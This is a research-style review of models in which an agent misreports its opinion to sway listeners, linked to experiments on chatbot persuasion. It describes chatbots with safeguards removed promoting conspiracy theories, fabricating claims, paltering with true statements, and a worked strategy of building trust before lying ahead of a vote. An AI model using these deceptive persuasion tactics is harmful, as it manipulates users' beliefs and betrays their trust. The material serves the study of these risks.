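A = 1/ζ + (1/(κζ)) · ρ/(1 + ρ)

The peak narrows as A increases. For an honest agent, the second part of A is zero, so A no longer depends on ρ. An honest agent therefore determines where the listeners' opinions gather but not how closely, because a meeting with an honest agent adds pull and noise in the same proportion as any other meeting.

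Misreporting narrows the peak slightly. Glendinning and colleagues plot the case ζ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, in which the agent is half as influential as all the listeners together. With a target of 0, the standard deviation of opinions is about 0.21 if the agent is honest and 0.19 if κ = 1. With the cooperative's ρ of 0.02, the difference is about one percent. Misreporting by a speaker with modest influence is therefore unlikely to explain why a large population ends up tightly packed around a target.

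When the target is 0.5, the peak lies slightly above it, because the noise is weaker toward the end of the scale. The average is still 0.5 if P is constant.

The published formula for an off-centre target is inconsistent when P = 1 − x². Glendinning and colleagues derive it by assuming that the listeners' average equals the target, but for an honest agent with a target of 0.5 and ζ = 0.1, the resulting distribution has an average of 0.56. Solving for the average and the distribution together gives about 0.71 when ρ is 0.5. The listeners themselves cause the shift. When a listener near an end of the scale meets one nearer the middle, the one nearer the middle moves further, which pushes the average outward. This push persists because noise keeps opinions spread out.

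### Clusters beyond the agent's reach

Under bounded confidence, the density shows how much of a population an agent can gather. The simulations use a softened confidence rule because the calculation needs a derivative. Listeners give full weight to opinions within 0.1 of their own, smoothly declining weight to those between 0.1 and 0.2 away, and none to those further away. In Estrada and colleagues' run without an agent, the population splits into clusters and leaves very few people near 0. In their run with an agent at 0, a ρ of 0.1 and a κ of 0.01, everybody gathers at 0.

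As κ grows, separate clusters form on either side of the target. At κ = 1 in Glendinning and colleagues' simulations, each of the two side clusters is denser than the one at the target. This fits the trade-off between the benefit of a lie and its penalty. For an isolated listener at distance D, with a sharp confidence radius R, the level below which the agent is willing to lie becomes

κ̃ = R·D/(D − R)²

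The level for κ, unlike the level for ν, does not depend on the time step. With R = 0.2, it is about 1.1 for a listener at a distance of 0.5 and 0.31 for one at a distance of 1. An agent with κ = 1 lies only to people within about 0.52 of its target. The rest influence one another and form their own clusters.

The growth of the side clusters is better established than the exact κ at which they appear. For a distant listener, the equation for the best report has more than one solution, one of which is always the truth. The dishonest solution is hard to find numerically, so a coarse calculation can miss it and return the truth instead. Glendinning and colleagues needed a grid 128 times finer for the reports than for the density, and they note that the scale of κ depends on the solver's tolerance. When clusters appear in such a simulation, a finer grid is needed before concluding that the penalty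 protected those listeners.

Even when clusters remain, the average opinion seems to move steadily toward the target. Glendinning and colleagues conjecture that the squared distance between the two always decreases. It decreased in their runs with a small and a large κ, but they have no proof.

### Two agents with different targets

When there is only one agent and listeners hear everything, misreporting changes how quickly their opinions change but not their final opinions. When a rival agent is present, misreporting also changes the final opinions.

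Suppose several agents, numbered p, each have a target x_p, an influence ρ_p and a penalty κ_p. For constant P, their pulls on the average simply add up:

dm/dt = P Σ_p w_p (x_p − m), with w_p = ρ_p(1 + P/κ_p)

The average stops moving when the pulls cancel, which happens at

m = Σ_p w_p x_p / Σ_p w_p

This is an average of the targets, weighted by each agent's influence and speed-up. If all agents have the same κ, the speed-ups cancel and the weights depend only on influence.

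Glendinning and colleagues simulate one agent with a target of 0.5 and an influence of 0.02 against another with a target of -0.5 and an influence of 0.1. Both have κ = 0.1, and P = 1. The formula gives

m = (0.02 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5)/0.12 = −1/3

The simulated average also settled there, whether opinions began evenly spread or in two clusters, around 0.7 and -0.6.

However, κ = 0.1 violates the range condition, which requires κ to be at least 3 for these targets. At -1/3, the formula gives reports of about 8.8 for the weaker agent and about -2.2 for the stronger one, but the scale runs only from -1 to 1. The result is therefore correct for the equation but not for agents whose reports must stay on the scale.

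Glendinning and colleagues do not publish a version with clipped reports, but the balance is easy to calculate if all listeners hold the same opinion x. The weaker agent can report at most 1, so it pulls with 0.02(1 − x). The stronger agent is close enough to its target to use its unclipped report, −0.5 − 10(x + 0.5), and pulls with 0.1(−5.5 − 11x). The two pulls cancel at x = −0.53/1.12, or about −0.47, where the stronger agent's report is −0.77, which is within the allowed range.

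Clipping hurts the weaker agent more because the listeners are far from its target, where its lies are largest under the formula. Noise would reduce the effect by spreading the listeners out. If their opinions formed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average would settle at roughly -0.36. The published average of -1/3 is exact when both agents are honest, or when both have the same κ of at least 3.

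Rivalry also gives each agent a reason to lie besides speed. Suppose two equally influential agents have targets of -0.5 and 0.5, and the listeners hear everything and share one opinion. If both agents are honest, the listeners settle at 0. If only the agent at 0.5 misreports, without a penalty, it reports 1 and the listeners settle at 0.25. If both misreport, the listeners settle at 0 again. Each agent does better by lying whatever the other does, but when both lie, neither brings the listeners closer to its target than if both were honest, and each bears any burden of lying. *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* studies a game of this kind among many misreporters.

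### How a weak agent can gain from a strong rival

Under bounded confidence, an agent can benefit from a rival. Estrada and colleagues call an agent with a large κ weak and one with a small κ strong, and they describe how a strong agent can bring people within reach of a weak one.

Suppose the weak agent has a target of 0.25 and κ = 1, the strong agent has a target of -0.25 and κ = 0.01, and they have equal influence. R is 0.2, and an isolated listener starts at 0.9.

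1. On its own, the weak agent would never move this listener. At a distance of 0.65, the lie is not worth its penalty, and the listener ignores the truth.
2. The strong agent is willing to lie at this distance and leads the listener down the scale.
3. At about 0.77 the listener comes within 0.52 of the weak agent's target. The weak agent starts to lie too, and both pull downward.
4. Below 0.25 the agents pull in opposite directions. The listener stops at about 0.15, where the two pulls are equal.

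The weak agent ends up with a listener 0.1 from its target instead of 0.65. However, a listener who starts at exactly 0.25 also gets drawn down to 0.15, which hurts the weak agent. Whether the rival helps overall depends on how many people start out of the weak agent's reach.

Glendinning and colleagues find the same pattern when they simulate a whole population. They give both agents an influence of 0.05, set their targets at 0.25 and -0.25, and fix the second agent's κ at 0.01. When the first agent has the same κ, all opinions converge to 0. When its κ is larger, the population splits, and the cluster near 0.25 shifts slightly toward the rival's target. That cluster shrinks as the first agent's κ grows, so the weaker agent is still at a disadvantage.

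A strong rival does not help in every model. In *Control of kinetic opinion dynamics in popularity-adaptive social networks*, Albi, Calzola and Piu (2025) simulate a million people. Half are followers, and the rest are split equally between two leader groups with target opinions of -0.5 and 0.5. Leaders do not misreport. Their real opinions are pushed toward their group's target, and a penalty limits the push. When both groups have a penalty weight of 1, each holds its position and the followers divide, with a stable cluster in the middle. When one group's penalty weight rises to 100, the other group wins over all the followers.

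The outcomes differ because a misreporting agent's own opinion never moves, so a weak agent is still at its target when a rival brings listeners within range. Weakly supported leaders can be persuaded and drift away from their target, so nobody remains there to keep the followers in place.

In the same simulations, influence depends on how many contacts a person has, and people with unpopular opinions lose contacts, so a speaker's ρ would change over time. In one test, the followers' opinions started between 0.1 and 0.6, much closer to the leaders at 0.5 than to those at -0.5. When neither group of leaders worked to keep its contacts, both lost influence and the followers mostly kept their opinions. When only the leaders at -0.5 worked to keep theirs, they gradually attracted the followers and eventually the rival leaders too. When both groups did, two lasting camps formed with a small group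 between them.

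## Listeners who discount what they are told

Every listener so far has taken the agent's stated opinion as sincere and moved toward it. Members of a real cooperative might be warier. If they know that one member wants no change and hear that member demand deep cuts, they may treat the demand as a bargaining position and discount it. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much a speaker can gain by exaggerating to people who expect it.

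### What talk conveys when lying is free

The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender knows a fact that a receiver does not, and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Messages cost nothing, the two want somewhat different actions, and the receiver knows this. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the sender divides the possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in the original proof and repaired them. The theorem itself is correct.)

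*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) uses the best-known example. The fact t is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The receiver wants an action equal to t, the sender wants t + b, and each loses the square of the difference between the action taken and the one they want. With b = 0.1, the most the sender can credibly convey is whether t is above or below 0.3. The receiver responds with 0.65 if told it is above and 0.15 if told it is below, the midpoints of the two intervals. The cutoff is 0.3 because a sender who knows that t is 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Any finer message would tempt some senders to overstate t, so the receiver would not believe it. If b is 1/4 or more, the sender cannot credibly convey anything.

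The same reasoning applies to the cooperative if the hidden fact is the agent's true opinion. Suppose a member at 0.4 knows that the agent can lie freely. Nearly every agent with an opinion below 0.4 would like to seem as extreme as possible, so the member learns from a report of -1 only that the agent wants something lower than 0.4. If all opinions from -1 to 0.4 seem equally likely, the member should treat the report as their average, -0.3. An agent with a target of 0 then pulls with a strength of 0.7, which is half the 1.4 it would get from a credulous listener but more than the 0.4 it would get by telling the truth and being believed. An agent whose real opinion is -0.9 also gets 0.7, less than the 1.3 it would get by telling the truth and being believed. Discounting removes the average advantage of lying, but moderate agents still gain from sounding extreme.

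### Overstatement that fools nobody

Kartik adds a penalty on lying, which in the main example equals k times the square of the gap between the claim and the truth. Nearly every sender still overstates and incurs the penalty, even though the receiver sees through the exaggeration.

When b = 0.25 and k = 1, a sender at 0.5 claims about 0.74, and the receiver, who knows how much such senders exaggerate, correctly infers 0.5. If the same sender claimed 0.5, the receiver would allow for the usual exaggeration and infer about 0.28. Telling the truth would therefore mislead the receiver in the direction the sender doesn't want.

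This discounting works only while the sender can still make a higher claim. In the example, every sender whose true value is about 0.66 or higher claims 1, so the receiver can infer only that the truth lies in that range. Kartik proves that some bunching at the top occurs however large k is. The misreporting agent faces the same limit when its ideal report is below -1 or above 1. A larger k reduces both the exaggeration and the bunching. Without the penalty, the sender's claims would convey nothing at b = 0.25, so the penalty makes the sender more informative, though not honest.

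Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, assume that some receivers take every message literally. Their main application is a financial analyst who addresses a whole market and cares about its average response. They cite evidence that analysts' recommendations are too optimistic and that investors respond differently to the same recommendation. If a share q of receivers is credulous and claims have no upper limit, an analyst who wants the average response to be too high by b overstates by b/q. With b = 0.1 and a quarter of the market credulous, the overstatement is 0.4. The credulous investors act 0.4 too high and everyone else acts correctly, so the average is 0.1 too high. If only a tenth is credulous, the analyst overstates by 1 and gets the same average, so more scepticism in the market doesn't hurt the analyst but leaves the remaining credulous investors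 much worse off.

When the sender faces a single receiver who may be credulous, the exaggeration is the same size, but the sender dislikes the result because a credulous receiver would go much further than the sender wants. Kartik shows that a probability q of meeting such a receiver restrains the sender just as a lying penalty of k = q/(1 − q) would.

That restraint is largely missing from the opinion model. A credulous investor acts on the whole exaggerated figure at once, whereas a credulous member of the cooperative moves only one five-hundredth of the way toward a report in each step. The agent can therefore report -1 for a long time before anyone moves further than it wants. Models of opinion change need some other limit on lying, such as a penalty or the risk of exposure.

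### Decoding a report

Glendinning and colleagues do not include listeners who discount, but their formula makes it possible to work out what such a listener could infer. The calculations below are an illustration and not results of theirs. In the large-population model with P = 1, the agent reports

y = x_d − (x − x_d)/κ

to a listener at x, where κ is the rescaled penalty weight. A listener who knows this rule, κ and their own opinion can solve for the agent's true opinion:

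1. Multiply by κ to get κy = κx_d − x + x_d.
2. Collect the terms in x_d to get x_d = (κy + x)/(κ + 1).

With κ = 1, a member at 0.4 who hears −0.4 can calculate the target as (−0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0. If the member then moves toward 0 instead of −0.4, the pull falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the same as for an honest agent. When every member does this, the time to halve the distance rises from 17.3 back to 34.7, so the agent incurs the penalty for misreporting without persuading members any faster.

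An agent that expects this decoding will change its reports. The member responds only half as strongly to any change in the report, so the agent gains half as much by lying and its best report shrinks to -0.2. The old rule wrongly decodes -0.2 as 0.1, so the member has to discount less. If s is the change in the decoded opinion for each unit of change in the report, the agent's reports and the member's decoding are consistent when s = κ/(κ + s). For κ = 1, s is about 0.62. The agent reports about -0.25, and the member again works out that the target is 0. The agent is now in the trap that Kartik describes. Telling the truth would not help it, because the member would decode a report of 0 as 0.15.

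**If the listener does not know κ**, one report fits many agents. Under the original rule, a report of -0.4 to a member at 0.4 could have come from any of these:

| κ | Agent's true opinion |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | -0.2 |
| Unlimited (honest agent) | -0.4 |

A member who gives equal weight to κ = 1 and κ = 3 will settle on -0.1. Both agents then have a pull of 0.5, instead of 0.4 for κ = 1 and 0.6 for the more truthful κ = 3. Misplaced suspicion reduces the pull of honest agents most. If the member applies the rule for κ = 1 to an honest agent at 0, the decoded opinion is 0.2 and the pull halves. If all listeners treated an honest agent this way, it would need about 69 time units to halve the distance.

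Listeners need to discount a statement less when it goes against the speaker's suspected bias. Kartik and colleagues describe a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the receiver is unsure whether the sender is biased. In that model, news that a biased sender would not want to give is credible. Similarly, a member who suspects the agent of wanting cuts has little reason to discount a statement in favour of a rise.

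A second report can also reveal κ. If the member hears -0.4 while at 0.4 and later hears -0.2 while at 0.2, only κ = 1 and a target of 0 fit both reports. An honest agent would have given the same report both times. Two members with different opinions could also work out κ by comparing the reports they hear. The method assumes that the agent follows the rule exactly. If conversations were noisy, members would have to estimate κ and the target statistically.

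Uncertainty about bias can hurt the biased party too. The economist Eric Rasmusen studies someone who relies on an intermediary to collect and pass on information, and who might secretly bias the intermediary's reports. That person does best when any bias is certain to be discovered, and a chance of discovery may be no better for them than secrecy. This is plausibly because an audience that cannot rule out hidden bias discounts everything the intermediary says.

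The formula stops working when the report is at the end of the scale. With κ = 0.1 and a target of 0, the agent would like to report an opinion of -4 to the member at 0.4, but the scale ends at -1, so it reports -1. The formula decodes this as 0.27. But any agent with an opinion of 0.27 or lower would also have reported -1, so the report gives only an upper limit. If the member takes 0.27 as the agent's opinion, the report pulls it about a third as strongly as an honest report would. If the member considers everything from -1 to 0.27 equally likely, it estimates -0.36, and the pull is almost twice as strong as that of an honest report. The effect of the lie so depends on what the member believes about agents in general.

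If only some listeners discount what they are told, the agent keeps part of its advantage. The table uses κ = 1 and a target of 0, and assumes that the agent cannot tell which listeners are credulous and that both sides have adjusted to each other.

| Credulous share | Report to a member at 0.4 | Pull if credulous | Pull if discounting | Time to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | -0.40 | 0.80 | n/a | 17.3 |
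| Half | -0.31 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 24.9 |
| None | -0.25 | n/a | 0.40 | 34.7 |

As credulous members become rarer, the agent lies less, whereas the financial analyst lies more. This is because the analyst wants a particular average response and exaggerates until the market gives it, while the agent wants as much movement as it can get at each step and exaggerates until the penalty outweighs the gain.

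Discounting also protects the individual much less than a reader might infer from the table. In the row with equal shares, sceptical members correct for the agent's exaggeration but take their neighbours' opinions, which the agent has already moved, at face value. The two halves of the cooperative stay within 0.01 of each other all the way to the target. To escape the agent's influence, a sceptic would have to discount the credulous members' opinions as well.

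### Lies that weaken ties

A listener who cannot decode a lie may still react to discovering one. Barrio, Govezensky and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamics of deceptive interactions in social networks*, simulate networks of people who each have a true opinion x and a public opinion y, the average of what they tell their friends. In every exchange, each person weighs the benefits of lying, such as appearing to agree with a friend, against the risk of discovery. The strength of the tie between persons i and j then changes at a rate proportional to

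|x_i + y_i + x_j + y_j| − 1 − (1 − e)(size of i's lie to j + size of j's lie to i)

The parameter e is society's tolerance of lies, from 0 (full punishment) to 1 (no punishment). When a tie's strength reaches zero, it breaks and a new tie forms elsewhere.

In the simulations, honest people with similar opinions formed small, close groups, and people who told more lies connected the groups. Almost all the lies brought the speaker closer to a friend's public opinion. Removing punishment slightly reduced the number of liars, which surprised Barrio and colleagues. They compare this result with research that found more lying in schools with harsh punishment. The effect was small, so it is weak evidence against punishing lies.

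This model represents lost trust in some odd ways. Two honest friends who both hold an opinion of 0.2 score 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so their tie weakens although they agree and neither has lied. The punishment also depends on the true opinions, so every lie counts as discovered. A weakened tie carries as much influence as a strong one until it breaks. New ties start at full strength, so a liar who loses friends takes no bad reputation to new ones.

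Speakers can also lose listeners by changing position too quickly. Bautista (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics in Bounded Confidence Models with Manipulative Agents*, gives the example of politicians who reverse a policy in small steps to keep their voters. In one simulation, 100 listeners started between -0.6 and 0.6 with a confidence radius of 0.1, while a group of manipulators moved steadily from -0.6 to 1 over 80 rounds. Fifteen manipulators took 21 listeners with them to the extreme, while ten shifted opinions upward but took nobody beyond 0.7. Influence in this model depends on distance, not honesty, so manipulators who lose listeners can regain them by moving back within range, even though a person who has caught a speaker lying may continue to distrust them.

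### How exposure would change the best strategy

Glendinning and colleagues leave two topics to future work: trust, and what happens when listeners catch the agent lying. The simplest addition to their model would be to let the agent's influence ρ fall after it is caught. An example of such a rule, which again is not theirs, shows that it would change when the agent lies as well as how many lies it tells.

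Suppose all 49 members start at 0.5, the target is 0, P = 1 and the vote is at time 20. While the agent reports -1, its risk of exposure is about 10 percent per time unit. Exposure permanently reduces ρ from 0.02 to 0. The agent wants the members' expected opinion at the vote to be as close to 0 as possible.

| Strategy | Chance of exposure | Expected opinion at the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Truth throughout | 0% | 0.34 |
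| -1 throughout | 86% | 0.27 |
| -1 for 11 time units, then truth for 9 | 67% | 0.31 |
| Truth for 9 time units, then -1 for 11 | 67% | 0.24 |

Without the risk of exposure, the agent would report -1 from the start and bring the members to 0.005. With the risk, its best plan is to tell the truth for about nine time units and then lie until the vote. An exposed agent loses whatever influence it still had to use, which is greatest at the beginning. About half of the gap between the last two rows would exist without any exposure, because the truth moves the members most while they are still far from the target. If the risk doubles to 20 percent, the agent lies only in the last six time units or so. At 5 percent, it lies almost from the start.

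How far ρ falls after exposure matters as much as the risk of exposure. If an exposed agent keeps half its influence and tells the truth from then on, lying from the start gives an expected opinion of 0.234 and waiting nine time units before lying gives 0.231, so the agent has almost no reason to be honest first. A modeller therefore needs evidence on how much trust people withdraw after discovering a lie, and for chatbots that means measuring it in users.

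The same order of truth and lies appears in an economic model of reputation by Sobel, which Kartik and colleagues summarise. The receiver does not know whether the sender is a friend or an opponent. An opponent reports truthfully in the early periods to build credibility, then exploits that credibility in the late ones. In another model, by Olszewski, the sender also cares about seeming honest. If that concern is strong enough and the receiver has some independent information to check the sender against, truthful communication is the only equilibrium.

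In a model of the misreporting agent, a record of honest reports is weak evidence of honesty when a decision with a fixed date is approaching. An agent that expects to keep advising the same people has no final period in which its reputation stops mattering, so the threat of exposure should restrain it for longer.

When the agent reports to each listener privately, each may discover a different lie, or none, so the model needs a separate influence ρ_i for each listener and a rule for how news of a lie spreads. If listeners who catch the agent tell nobody, each lie risks its influence over only one of its 49 listeners, but if they tell everybody, a single discovered lie can end its influence over all of them.

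## How far chatbot users move

The cooperative's listeners move one five-hundredth of the way toward a report in each step. No observation of real people supports this figure, but for chatbots, experimental data can replace it. In a typical experiment, people rate how much they agree with a statement, talk to a chatbot that argues for or against it, and rate the statement again.

### From a survey result to a response weight

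The number a model needs is the share of the gap that one conversation closes. Call it the response weight, w:

w = average shift / average distance from the position the chatbot argues for

Suppose people start at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, the chatbot argues for 100, and they end up 10 points higher than a control group that talked about something else. They started 60 points from the chatbot's position, so the weight w is 10/60, or about 0.17. On a scale from -1 to 1, the shift is 0.2 and the distance is 1.2, which gives the same weight.

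When the listeners in the cooperative all agree, the agent takes 50·ln 1.2, or about 9.1, time units to close a sixth of the gap. A chatbot conversation that closes a sixth of the gap therefore has the same effect as 91 steps of the earlier simulations. An honest chatbot with a target of 0 would move a member from 0.5 to 0.42. A chatbot that claimed its opinion was -1 would move the same member to 0.25, provided the member also moved a sixth of the way toward the exaggerated position.

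The weight w is easier to calculate from experiments that push similar people in opposite directions, because the starting opinion x cancels. Let U be the shift toward the top of the scale and D the shift toward the bottom. If the weight is the same in both directions, U = w(top − x) and D = w(x − bottom). Adding the two gives w = (U + D)/(width of the scale).

These weights are rough. Chatbots mostly give reasons, not numbers, so calculating the weights requires assuming that arguing for a statement is the same as reporting 100. If the people in the example took the chatbot to be at 80, they were only 40 points away and the weight is 0.25. An average shift of 10 points could also mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that a sixth of them moved all the way to 100 and the rest didn't move.

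### What one conversation does

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about political issues for nine minutes on average. The conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points, which is a weight of 0.19 if participants started at 50 on average.

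A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders on ten British policy questions. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the questions, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a chatbot.

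| Persuader | Shift in points | Weight if people started at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 0.09 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 0.14 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 0.17 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 0.19 |
| Chatbots | 13.9 | 0.28 |

The chatbots' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the chatbots to the debaters' speed and length, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and machine persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness.

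Slowing a chatbot down takes about four points off its effect without changing its position. The interaction function P can't represent this, because it depends only on opinions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models told to argue a side moved people, while models left to their own political leaning had no detectable effect. An honest agent in the equations persuades just by stating its opinion, whereas a chatbot apparently has to argue for a position.

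How far users move also depends on the topic. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, six-minute conversations in American trials by Lin and colleagues moved support for presidential candidates by nearly four points out of 100. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, participants gave their opinions on a scale from -5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). One version of the chatbot moved opinions down by 0.96 and another moved them up by 0.38. The two-way formula gives a weight of 0.13. With equal weights, the shift is larger toward the more distant end, so the formula also implies that participants started at about 2.2.

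The highest weights come from people who had not made up their minds. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, belief started at 55 out of 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, which gives a weight of 0.26. With three newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, the weight was about 0.4.

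Some people also moved much further than others. Costello and colleagues estimated that the two versions of the chatbot would leave similar people 17.5 points apart in the quarter of participants who were hardest to move and 39.1 points apart in the quarter who were easiest. These differences correspond to weights of about 0.18 and 0.39. People who trusted AI more moved further, in either direction, and frequent users of AI moved less. Political identification and age made no reliable difference. A model that gives everybody a weight of 0.28 therefore leaves out the fact that a chatbot could bring one group to its target in half as many conversations as another.

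People can change their opinions without changing what they do or say. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a chatbot did raise real donations to a charity, by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers. But Costello and colleagues found a gap between what participants believed and what they said they would post. After a chatbot had argued against a theory, the share who said they would post in its favour fell by 23.9 points. After Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 had argued for one, belief rose by more than 20 points, but the share who said they would post in its favour rose by less than nine. Listeners in the opinion models are always truthful, whereas these participants would apparently have kept some of their new beliefs to themselves.

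### Whether distance matters

The idea behind bounded confidence, that people ignore views too far from their own, has a basis in psychology. In 1957, Carl Hovland, O. J. Harvey and Muzafer Sherif played recorded talks about prohibition to people in Oklahoma, which had recently voted on the subject. Listeners whose views were close to a talk's position tended to find it fair, while those far from it tended to call it propaganda and think it was further from their own view than it was. Committed listeners changed their minds less than moderates did.

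In 1966, Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko varied the distance more systematically. Students, most of whom believed that people need about eight hours of sleep, read an essay recommending somewhere from eight hours to none. Some were told that the author was a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist, and others that he was a YMCA director. The director persuaded students most when he recommended three hours, and less when he went lower. The physiologist's influence kept growing as his recommendation fell to one hour.

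On a scale from -1 to 1, those peaks lie at distances of 1.25 and 1.75. The radius of 0.2 used for the cooperative corresponds to 48 minutes of sleep. Few students have strong commitments about sleep, but many people in Oklahoma had them about prohibition, so a realistic radius presumably depends on the issue as well as on the speaker. Influence also fell past the peak without vanishing. This helps a misreporting agent, because a small error near the top of a smooth curve barely reduces its influence.

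A narrow radius fits the chatbot results poorly. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average shift was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 among people who had initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. Anybody below 50 is at least 50 points from a chatbot arguing for 100, or 1.0 on the cooperative's scale. With a radius of 0.2, they should not have moved. If those who disagreed started at 25 on average, their weight was 0.20, almost the same as the 0.19 for everybody, which is what a constant P would produce.

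In the 2026 experiments, 48 percent of initial opponents became supporters after talking to a chatbot, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on which group the human came from. The chatbots' lead over humans was also larger among people who agreed less at the outset. It was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 at the 75th. This second comparison is weaker evidence about how far people move, because it measures the chatbots' lead rather than their effect and because, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, people who already agree have less room to move.

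Hackenburg and colleagues tested several ways of giving chatbots information about the user's opinion, including the user's initial rating and written reasons. Personalisation of every kind added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. Bounded confidence could still explain how chatbots persuade if they lead people in small steps within a conversation, keeping each message close to what the user already accepts. But knowing the user's opinion should then help a great deal, because a message outside the range the user accepts has no effect. The small gain fits the model in which listeners hear everything, since the agent there only needs to know which side of the target they are on.

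The experiments vary how a chatbot argues but not how extreme a position it claims to hold, so they cannot show whether overstating its position makes it more persuasive. Among the studies here, only the one about sleep directly addresses this, and it suggests that overstatement works up to a point that depends on the speaker's credibility.

In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, chatbots tried either to weaken or to strengthen participants' stated views. They lowered people's confidence in those views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could raise it. Someone who keeps the same opinion but holds it less firmly may be easier to move next time, but a model with one number per person cannot represent this loss of confidence.

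### What is left after some months

In the central model, listeners keep the opinions the agent leaves them with, but real users drift back toward their earlier views. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 work, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 follow-up, five to ten months after the conversations, the chatbots' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a lasting effect on donations.

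A constant rate of fading does not fit both follow-ups. If a shift shrank to 39 percent of its size each month, less than 1 percent would be left after five months, but the later study found 14 percent left after five to ten months. The two studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is rough. It still seems that most of a shift fades within weeks and a small part stays.

An anchor of the kind Friedkin and Johnsen described captures the first part. To see what it does to a campaign, let D be the distance from a listener's anchor to the position the chatbot reports, and d the listener's displacement from the anchor just after a conversation. By the next conversation only a fraction f of that displacement is left. The conversation then closes a share w of the remaining gap:

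d(new) = f·d + w(D − f·d)

The displacement stops growing when d(new) equals d, which happens at

d = w·D / [1 − f(1 − w)]

The table assumes a weight of one sixth and that 40 percent of any shift remains after a month. It shows the opinion of a member of the cooperative with an anchor at 0.5 just after each conversation.

| Conversations | Share of the distance covered | Honest chatbot at 0 | Chatbot reporting -1 |
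|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Weekly | 0.51 | 0.245 | past the target |
| Daily | 0.87 | 0.065 | past the target |

An honest chatbot never gets the member to 0 when there is an anchor, but a dishonest one can hold the member there if they talk every week. Without an anchor, exaggeration would only save time. Fading therefore gives a persuader a reason to exaggerate even without a deadline. The calculation assumes that people respond fully to the exaggerated position and that the fiftieth conversation works as well as the first. Hackenburg and colleagues say the effect of repeated conversations still needs testing.

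If a seventh of each shift is permanent, the model also has to move the listener's anchor a little after every conversation. Over enough conversations, even a listener who mostly drifts back will end up with a different opinion.

### Arguments for something false

A misreporting agent lies about its own opinion, but most of the experimental evidence on dishonest chatbots concerns lies about facts. That evidence is still relevant to the assumption that listeners take what they hear at face value.

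Costello and colleagues first removed the safeguards from a version of GPT-4o and allowed it to lie. It was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. A fact-checking system rated 26.5 percent of its substantive claims false when it promoted a theory and 11.8 percent when it debunked one. The ordinary GPT-4o did almost as well, raising belief by 11.9 points when it promoted a theory and lowering it by 12.9 when it debunked one. Although the average changes were similar, debunking moved 16 percent of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent for promotion.

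Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. In the 2026 experiments on policy, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. So listeners who discount a speaker's claims, as economists expect them to, would need a reason for suspicion other than the claims themselves.

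False claims do not seem to persuade better than true ones. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information. It made more false claims but was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. However, methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When a later version of GPT-4o was told to pack its replies with information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. This is probably because a model pressed for more facts runs out of true ones, which would make the inaccuracy a by-product of volume rather than a persuasion technique.

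An instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in conspiracy belief to 4.6 points and left debunking roughly as effective as before, at 11.0 points. Part of the drop came from the 15 percent of conversations in which the chatbot failed to argue for the theory and often ended up presenting true facts against it. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64 percent of the ordinary model's effect. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, which a penalty on false statements would not catch.

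A chatbot does not always misreport when its operator tells it to. GPT-5.2 promoted the conspiracy theory in only 21 percent of the conversations in which it was instructed to. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. In the same experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 complied 97 percent of the time and Grok 4 94 percent.

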